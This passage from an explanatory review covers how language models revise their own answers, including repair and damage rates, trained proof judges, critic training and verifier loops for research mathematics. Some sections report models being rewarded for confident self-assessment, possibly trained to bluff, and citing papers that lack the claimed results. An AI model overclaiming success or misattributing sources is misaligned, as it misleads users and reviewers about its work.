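All five models improved on satisfiability problems after revising their answers, and they rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice BBEH, where two models got slightly worse and only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by a statistically significant amount. Models can therefore correct some of their own reasoning errors, at least on tasks with an explicit check.

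Some of the gain on satisfiability may have come from better instructions, though. Stav and colleagues first asked the model for an assignment that satisfied every clause, and only in the second prompt told it to check the clauses one by one. They took care not to add new facts or constraints in the revision prompts, but the test would have been stronger if the first prompt had included the same clause-by-clause check. They also didn't test whether using the extra computation to generate several independent answers would have worked as well.

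Stav and colleagues had two other models rate BBEH's 23 sub-tasks by how easy their answers were to verify and how much reasoning they required. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning). Logic puzzles such as "who owns the zebra?" gained 16.2 percentage points, while movie recommendations lost 4.3. Ease of verification doesn't fully explain the gains, since the zebra puzzles were rated fairly low on it.

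Word games provided the clearest case of needless revision. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also changed most of its clues (85.0%), but its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289.

### Where repeated revision leads

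Two numbers are enough for a rough prediction of what further rounds will do. Let $p_t$ be the share of answers that are right after $t$ rounds. As before, $\alpha$ is the repair rate and $\beta$ is the damage rate. The next round keeps a share $1-\beta$ of the right answers and repairs a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, so

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-\beta) + (1-p_t)\,\alpha.$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, which happens when $(1-p)\,\alpha = p\,\beta$. Solving for $p$ gives the limit:

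$$p^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

This is also the break-even point of the stopping rule described earlier. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation also shows how quickly accuracy approaches the limit:

$$p_t - p^* = (1-\alpha-\beta)^t\,(p_0 - p^*).$$

Each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and its long-run value by $1-\alpha-\beta$. If the two rates stay fixed, the long-run value doesn't depend on the quality of the first answers, which only affects the size of the initial gap.

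Stav and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all questions, so to get the rates we divide by the share of answers that started wrong or right. On satisfiability, Mistral Large started with 34.6% of its answers right, and revision spoiled 2.1% of the total, so $\beta = 2.1/34.6 \approx 0.06$. It started with 65.4% wrong and repaired 32.5% of the total, so $\alpha = 32.5/65.4 \approx 0.50$. At these rates, accuracy would go from 34.6% to 65%, then 78%, then 84%, with smaller gains after that toward a limit of about 89%.

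On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 35% of the questions right. After revision, 13.25% of all its answers had changed from right to wrong and 12.75% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only half a percentage point although 26% of the answers had switched. The probability of a right answer becoming wrong was therefore $\beta \approx 0.38$, and that of a wrong answer becoming right was $\alpha \approx 0.20$. If these rates stayed constant over further revisions, accuracy would approach about 34%.

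The same calculation for other cases shows how much the rates depend on both the model and the task:

| Model and task | Right at first (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Right after one round (%) | Limit at fixed rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 93.6 | 100 |
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | 65.0 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 25 | 3 | 85.1 | 88 |
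| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 17 | 63 | 20.0 | 22 |

DeepSeek's gain on the exam looks less impressive when broken down this way. It first answered 27 of 200 questions correctly, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones and corrected 30 others. A model that abandons most of its right answers shows little ability to recognize them. With so few right at first, even switching between options more or less at random could raise the score.

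A strong model has the opposite problem, because it has many right answers to lose. At 95.5% on GSM8K, GPT-4 had about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so revision could raise its accuracy only if the repair rate was more than 21 times the damage rate. If the two-rate rule held exactly, the two successive falls that Huang and colleagues measured would imply a repair rate of about 32%, a damage rate of about 6% and an accuracy limit near 85%. These are rough figures from 200 questions, but they show how a model can repair a much larger share of its wrong answers than it damages of its right ones and still get worse overall.

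Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent rule in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated both rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict the accuracy of later rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, the loop still ended at about the same accuracy, as the rule predicts.

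Fixed rates are an idealization, though, because a model is likely to repair its easiest mistakes first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Mistral Large got 32.9% of the satisfiability problems wrong both before and after its single revision. If it can't solve any of those, its accuracy will never pass about 67%, however many rounds it gets. The predicted 89% assumes that it would repair half of them in the next round, as it did with its original mistakes.

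The puzzles with a perfect checker provide evidence that questions differ in this way. This checker never rejects a right answer, so $\beta = 0$ and, under the rule, accuracy should eventually reach 100% for any fixed repair rate above zero. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and then leveled off well below that.

The history in the prompt can also change the rates. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, so each round started from the same kind of prompt. Self-Refine keeps every draft and critique, so an early mistake can influence all the later rounds. Stav and colleagues always had the model choose the most probable next word. Under that setting, a model that repeats its previous response exactly will tend to repeat it again in the next round rather than fix it.

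### Finding the wrong step

Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the ability to locate errors separately, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model. The tasks included sorting words, multi-step arithmetic and keeping track of objects as people swapped them. Human annotators marked the first logical error in most of the solutions, and a program marked the rest. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

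The tested models had to give the number of the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly, so the task wasn't ambiguous.

More careful checking didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 had to reason about each step before judging it, its accuracy on the swapped objects rose from 65.3% to 90.7%, but its accuracy on logical deduction fell from 67.7% to 10.3%. Across the models, more elaborate checking also produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because every extra check is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

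Tyen and colleagues then gave the model the location of the first error and had it revise from there. Accuracy improved on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right. This supports the view that repair is easier than detection, but the model also no longer had to work out whether it had made a mistake. They also showed that the location doesn't have to come from a person. A small classifier they trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

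Finding and fixing mistakes remains difficult even when a model has the right answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating mistakes in students' mathematics even with a correct solution to compare against. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that would have led them to the answer without stating it. With these hints, the models' accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points.

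That modest gain may overstate what the hints contributed. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they couldn't spoil any right answers, and a second attempt without a hint might have fixed some of the mistakes. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, often because the model had started to repeat itself or drift away from the problem. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

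### The same error in a different speaker's message

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it alone when the error appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025) measured this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical errors in two positions. In one version the user's message contained the error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

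$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models, none of which had been trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

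Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the failure to the examples that developers use to teach models how to reply. In most of the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other.

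Most of the errors in the main test were planted, and some were much easier to spot than the errors a model makes itself. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Putting the other errors in a user's message can't help much if the model doesn't know that they are errors.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how the label on a message affects correction. Chen and colleagues inserted a false step, such as $5\times16=96$, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the false step word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, repeating the step under another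 label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry.

Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the false step inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the step apart with brackets or neutral tags raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, and presenting the step as a memory raised it by 53. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

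However, getting the models to reject a false step didn't clearly make their final answers more accurate. Accuracy changed by at most 17 points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant, although samples of 30 could easily miss a modest effect. The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false step, so relabeling mainly made them say that the step was wrong. That would help a person reading the reasoning more than a loop that only needs a better answer.

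Relabeling also has practical limits. Chen and colleagues knew which step was false because they had planted it, but a real loop would have to find it first. Some newer models also have less to gain. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false step every time, even without relabeling. The label's effect also depends on the surrounding instructions. Qwen2.5-72B almost never adopted a false claim from memory by default, but it did so 70% of the time when told to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

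### When exact feedback isn't enough

If a program reports every error correctly, the model no longer has to notice or locate errors, only fix them. Jiang and colleagues tested this case with the word and sentence tasks described earlier, and their results cast doubt on the idea that models can fix any error pointed out to them.

In one task, models had to write a text of an exact length that included certain words or phrases. After each draft, a program gave them the word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any required phrases that were missing. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded in only 43.0% and Qwen3 14B in 15.6%.

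Poor first drafts weren't the cause. Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same 240 drafts to revise. When the drafts came from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time and the larger Qwen3 14B succeeded 17.1% of the time. When the drafts came from Qwen, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%.

The models also differed in how they responded to a given request. Jiang and colleagues kept the draft fixed and gave exact feedback asking for different changes in length. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B often left the length unchanged, and its median change was zero for requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20.

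In 84.8% of failed attempts at the length task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Attempts with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after Jiang and colleagues controlled for how far the current draft was from the target.

Old drafts in the prompt might encourage this repetition, so once a model had started to repeat itself, Jiang and colleagues tried deleting them, keeping the current draft and the program's latest report. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to produce something new on its next attempt, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. But Llama still reached the target only 21.7% of the time, up from 10.8%, and GLM only 8.3%, up from 3.3%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models repeat themselves more.

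The near-perfect scores of the strongest models suggest that better models can overcome this problem on simple text constraints. The same may not be true of harder tasks, where even accurate feedback may give the model much less information about how to fix the mistake. Feedback such as "remove six words" practically describes the next edit, but a failed software test may show only that the program returned the wrong number, leaving the model to work out why.

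## Can a model be trained to judge its own work?

No program can check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language the way it can count words, so somebody has to read each step and decide whether it follows. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model trained to do this. Its researchers had found that learning to write proofs hadn't taught an earlier version to check them. When asked to write a proof and then evaluate it, the earlier version tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained judge easily found flaws. It could still improve a proof when given the judge's criticisms.

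### Rewarding the judge

DeepSeek trained the separate judge first. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The judge had to describe any problems in a proof and then give its own score, $s'$. If the mathematicians had given the proof a score of $s$, the judge earned

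$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A judge that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives it 0 earns nothing.

The weakness of this reward is that it doesn't depend on the critique. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by zero in its third line. A judge that misses this, invents an error in the seventh line and scores the proof 0 still gets the full reward. That might not matter to someone who only wants a grade, but in a loop the generator would rewrite the correct seventh line and leave the error in the third.

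To prevent this, DeepSeek had mathematicians score the critiques too, and trained a second judge (a "meta-verifier") to predict those scores. The second judge checks whether the alleged errors exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so an invented error could reduce that reward to zero. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the first judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

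The second judge produced those ratings, and the first judge had just been trained to earn high ratings from it, so 0.96 may overstate the quality of the critiques. The first judge got better at explaining its verdicts honestly, but it did not score the proofs any more accurately.

A second judge that reviews alleged errors can remove invented ones, but it is not well suited to finding errors the first judge never mentioned. To catch those, DeepSeek had the system write several critiques of each new proof in later rounds of training, and the second judge voted on them. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques had given it, or a perfect 1 if no critique contained a confirmed error. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds, and DeepSeek reports that its labels agreed well with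 expert judgments. However, if every critique misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as perfect, which trains the next judge to miss that error too.

### Rewarding an author who admits mistakes

DeepSeek then trained the generator to write a proof $Y$ followed by an assessment of it, $Z$, in the same format the judge used. Leaving aside a factor that cancels the reward if the format is wrong, the generator earned

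$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

Here $R_Y$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s$, and $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the self-assessment as a critique. If that rating is a perfect 1, the rewards work out as follows:

| Judge's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
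|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A generator that writes a very bad proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof accurately and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A good proof still earns a far higher reward than an accurate rating of a bad one, so the generator does best by finding and fixing as many problems as possible before answering.

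However, the generator can maximize its expected reward by claiming success without being very certain. Suppose it thinks its proof has a probability $q$ of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. Claiming success earns $q$ on average, and admitting failure earns $0.76q + 0.24(1-q)$, so claiming success earns more whenever $q$ is above one half. A generator that followed this incentive exactly would call a proof perfect when it was only 60% sure, which is one reason not to rely on a single self-assessment. The target is also still approximated, because $s$ comes from the trained judge. A generator that misses the same errors as the judge can earn the full reward for a wrong proof.

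### Two loops, and the competition results

The finished model both writes and judges, and DeepSeek ran it in two loops. In the simpler one, the model revises its own proof until it gives itself a perfect score or has made eight attempts, including the first draft. The researchers ran 32 sequences of attempts for each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. Average scores rose as they allowed more revisions, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored considerably above average. DeepSeek's own judge did the scoring, so the results show that the model had learned to write proofs that this judge scored highly and to predict those scores.

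For the hardest problems DeepSeek used a much larger loop:

1. Write 64 proofs and 64 separate critiques of each.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each one with eight of its critiques, chosen at random but with priority for those that report a problem.
4. Write a revised proof from every pair, which gives 512 new proofs, and add these to the pool.
5. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

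Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and four from China's 2024 national olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it typically identified the real faults in its own work. Identifying those faults is better evidence for the training than passing the checks, because the earlier version had failed to recognize its own flawed proofs.

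### Would a better prompt do as well?

Huang and Yang (2025) reached the same IMO score without any training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they prompted existing models to act as author and judge. The judge checks a solution step by step and sorts the problems it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. An optional prompted step then deletes mistaken complaints, a task DeepSeek trained its second judge to do. The author then revises the solution. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row.

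This loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and chose the one they judged best, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang ran their loop an unspecified number of times per problem, so the two methods may have used very different amounts of computation. A test by MathArena, an independent group that evaluates models on competitions, is more convincing. On a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

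Huang and Yang did not measure their judge's accuracy, but they had the impression that it seldom missed critical errors and that running it again usually caught those it had missed. If they were right, these models could already judge olympiad proofs well enough with careful prompting, and DeepSeek's training gave its own model an ability that the strongest models of the time partly had.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared prompting and training directly. They gave a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, three different instructions for judging proofs, and then trained it on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked right or wrong. Here is how it did on 204 other competition proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts:

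| Judge | Accepted proofs that were right (%) | Right proofs that it accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18.3 | 99.9 |
| Standard proof-grading prompt | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| Strict olympiad prompt | 57.6 | 87.1 |
| Standard prompt, after training | 54.0 | 94.6 |
| Strict prompt, after training | 49.7 | 95.8 |

With the general prompt, the judge accepted more than four wrong proofs for every right one. Changing the prompt helped about as much as training did. Training mostly made the wording of the prompt matter less, which helps anyone who doesn't know in advance which wording works.

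Mahdavi and colleagues doubted that training had improved the judge's understanding of mathematics. They tested it on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so about half of the solutions accepted by a guessing judge would have the right answer. Before training, 60.4% of the solutions the judge accepted had the right answer. After training, 62.6% did, a change within the noise, although the judge accepted far fewer solutions. The researchers suspect that it had learned to spot proofs that look incomplete.

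Proofs written by models make such shortcuts easy to learn. On one test set, a rule that rejected every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, and accepted any other proof that contained a row of three hyphens, was right 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1. The models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the ones that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens. Anyone who trains a judge on one collection of proofs and tests it on more of the same could mistake such a pattern for skill.

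### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

DeepSeek's second judge checks whether a critique is true. A true critique can still fail to help the generator improve its answer, so other researchers have rewarded critics based on the results of the revision.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL. A critic model reads a program and writes a critique, a separate generator revises the program, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Since a lucky generator can make a poor critique look good, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and training compares them with one another:

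$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

$R(y_i)$ is the reward for the revision that followed critique $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes critiques with a positive $A_i$ more likely. The critic learns nothing from a program if every critique leads to a revision that fixes it, or if none does.

Before this stage, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. The trained critic works without them. The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published figures.

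| Source of the critique | Solved after revision (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9 | – | – |
| The generator itself | 8.4 | 2.5 | 23 |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.4 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.8 | 5.1 | 11 |
| The generator, shown test results | 11.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

The fully trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. The imitation stage made the critic clearly better at telling working programs from broken ones, but the revised programs were no better than before because its advice broke more of the programs that already worked. Recognizing errors and giving good advice are evidently separate skills, and the second stage mainly taught the critic to give good advice.

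After three rounds, 15.2% of the problems were solved. The share would have been about 18% if the first round's repair and damage rates had held, so the later rounds again added less than the first. The same critic also improved programs by GPT-4o, a stronger model that it had not been paired with in training.

For tasks that tests can't score, such as summarization and conversation, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's preferences instead. In its method, RCO, the generator writes five revisions from each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the original answer. The critic's reward is the share of comparisons that the revisions win, with half a point for a tie. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, to reduce the effect of presentation order.

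Yu and colleagues compared RCO with the more usual method of training on a judge's choice between two critiques. With a critic based on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model, revisions won 70.8% of the time before training, 72.3% after training on the judge's choices, and 81.1% after RCO. With LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 75.8%, 72.9% and 84.3%, so rewarding critiques that merely looked good made the second critic slightly worse.

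A revision can improve on the original answer even when the critique was bad, because a capable generator may ignore the advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows a judge the whole exchange. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator (which the paper calls the actor) followed it, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether the result still fits the original request. This score is the critic's reward.

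To see what the critiques contributed, Kim and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-8B, revise the same drafts on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks where its drafts scored 72.33:

| Feedback given to the generator | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| The same generic critique every time | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of some other draft | 0.55 |
| Critique by an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
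| Critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole exchange | 2.78 |

The last three critics had 8 billion parameters each, and all of them beat the one with 120 billion. About a third of the best gain occurred without any critique, so experiments that leave out this control may overstate how much critique helps. Critiques of a different draft helped less, which shows that the full gain required more than text written in the style of feedback.

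Critics also worked best for the generator they had trained with. When Kim and colleagues used critiques to train Qwen3-8B itself, a critic tailored to it raised its score by 3.63 points, and one tailored to a much smaller model raised it by 2.29. Models did most of the scoring in these experiments, so a critic could in principle learn what the scoring model rates highly. But in a small blind test on 50 writing tasks, people also preferred the generator trained with the new critic, choosing it 35 times and the one trained with the large untrained critic 7 times.

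### From competitions to research

Since early 2026, several groups have applied such loops to research mathematics, where no answer key exists. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on the same Gemini model and working in ordinary language. The loop continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Feng and colleagues found that the model recognized flaws it had overlooked while writing if it judged the finished solution without the reasoning that had produced it. They suggest that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is, or that training rewards models for bluffing.

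Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems and earned 96% of the marks on those 29. Research questions were much harder. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier approved answers to 212. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these answers and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but interpreted the question in a way Erdős hadn't intended, often making it trivial. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, though some repeated solutions already in the literature.

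Of the answers the verifier approved, 68.5% were wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that the verifier approved, was probably much lower, because it also counts the wrong answers the verifier rejected, and nearly every candidate answer to an open problem is wrong. The 68.5% is the figure that matters to a mathematician who has to read the approved answers.

A newer Gemini model did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Aletheia ran twice with different versions of the model, and each run answered the same six problems and declined the other four. Most experts accepted 9 of the 12 solutions. At least one run solved each of the six problems, but a user without the experts' verdicts wouldn't have known which solution to trust.

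Later systems added memory and collaboration between models. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes several, including Danus, in which many copies of a model work in parallel and share a collection of established facts. A language model reviews each claim before it enters the collection. This review is weaker than a formal proof check, and any false claim it misses becomes available to every copy.

The newest system in this line is Pharos, a redesign of Danus for stronger models. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that Pharos, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry known as the Hartshorne conjecture. Pharos worked alone for 20 hours, while GPT-6 Astra without Pharos had failed even with an expert's guidance. Liu helped develop these systems and chose the examples, so the examples show what Pharos can do but not how often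 it is wrong.

In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published a more systematic measurement, *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that universities had built around existing models. At least two specialist referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Three problems received no passing solution, which accounts for at least 11 failures. Another four solutions failed on problems 1 to 3, although at least one system passed each of those. In total, at least 15 of the 39 solutions (38%) failed. Software faults that disrupted one system, Princeton's Momus, partly explain the failures.

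The referees repeatedly saw solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One submission from the UCLA system relied on a false lemma that it attributed to published work, and the referees found a counterexample. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a system built around a model can improve on the model alone, but at a high price. The UCLA system cost $4,799 to run on the ten problems, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

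### Checking a proof one step at a time

If errors occur in steps that a proof treats too briefly, an obvious remedy is to make the judge write those steps out in full. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a judge that divides a proof into small steps and expands each one. For every step, it has to record what comes from earlier in the proof, from outside literature, and from basic background. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misused theorem, and it then has to reconsider that verdict. A proof passes only if every step does.

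Sun tested it on 21 proofs that models had written for the first set of First Proof problems, 11 of them valid and 10 not. These are averages over three runs:

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted (of 10) | Right proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, reading the whole proof | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sun's step-by-step judge | 0 | 3.0 |

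All three simpler judges accepted a convincing but incorrect proof by Aletheia. The step-by-step judge rejected it, but gave 18 correct verdicts overall, the same as the judge that read one sentence at a time. It made one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection. That may be a good tradeoff in research, where a wrong theorem can do more damage than a delayed one. But ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the step-by-step judge never accepts one, since a judge that accepted a quarter of all wrong proofs would reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

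Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to find flaws or significant gaps. He suspects that its training included public discussion of these problems. If it didn't, the elaborate procedure adds little for that model. Mahdavi and colleagues, using easier problems and older models, had also found no benefit from judging proofs step by step.

The three valid proofs that the step-by-step judge rejected depended on assumptions that specialists leave unstated. One relied on a certain group being linear (that is, it can be written as a group of matrices), which experts in the field would take for granted but the general definition doesn't guarantee. The judge rejected the other two because a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The definition allows this, but it doesn't happen in practice with the kind of matrix in question. Supplying the missing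 background can fix this problem, and the judge accepted the first proof once it had the official solution.

The use of outside theorems is harder to check. The judge may find a real theorem in the literature, overlook one of its conditions, and approve a step that the theorem doesn't support. Sun's system doesn't recheck the steps it has accepted, so nothing would catch the mistake. Liu describes a newer judge, OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another tries to confirm them. It found mistakes in each of 11 preprints released by OpenAI. It also found an error that three leading models had missed in 12 rounds of reviewing a number theory paper. OSVerify's second agent, like DeepSeek's second judge, can only rule on errors that the first one flags.

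Even a perfect check of every step would have passed the 50 Erdős answers that solved the wrong problem. Aletheia had misinterpreted the question, but its reasoning was sound.

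## What changes when a hypothesis can be run against data?

When the candidate is a program instead of a written proof, and the target is a set of observations, the harness can run the program and compare its output with the data. The comparison is exact, and it shows the generator which outputs were wrong. But a program that matches all the data may still predict the next observation incorrectly.

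The ARC-AGI puzzles, introduced by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, suit this kind of loop well. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has at least two demonstration pairs (the median is three), each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colors. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and gets two attempts to apply it to a test grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can learn the rules in advance.

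### From a wrong rule to a better one

Here is a much smaller puzzle in the same style, invented for illustration, where 0 is an empty cell, 5 is gray and 2 is red:

```
Example 1              Example 2
input      output      input      output
5 0 0 0    2 0 0 0     0 0 0 5    0 0 0 2
5 0 5 0    2 0 5 0     0 0 0 5    0 0 0 2
5 0 5 0    2 0 5 0     5 0 0 5    5 0 0 2
```

1. Propose. In the first example the bar on the left turned red, so the generator writes a program that colors the leftmost bar red.
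2. Check. The harness runs the program on both inputs. The output for the first example is right. In the second, the program has colored the short bar on the left and ignored the tall one.
3. Report. Four of the 12 cells in the second example are wrong. The cell in row 3, column 1 should be 5 but is 2, and all three cells in column 4 should be 2 but are 5.
4. Revise. Position evidently doesn't decide which bar turns red. The tall bar turned red both times, so the new program colors the tallest bar. It gets every cell right, and the loop applies it to the test grid.

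For a rule $h$ and $n$ demonstration pairs, the approximated target in this loop is the share of pairs that the rule reproduces:

$$\hat{V}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

It rose from 1/2 to 1. The true target is whether $h$ gives the right output for the test grid.

A loop that keeps the best of many failed programs also has to decide which one is closest to success, and that is less clear. A program that colors every bar red gets three cells wrong across the two examples and solves neither. The leftmost-bar program gets four cells wrong but solves one example. The loop would therefore revise the all-red program if it counted wrong cells, and the leftmost-bar program if it counted solved examples.

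### Rules in plain language, in code and in training data

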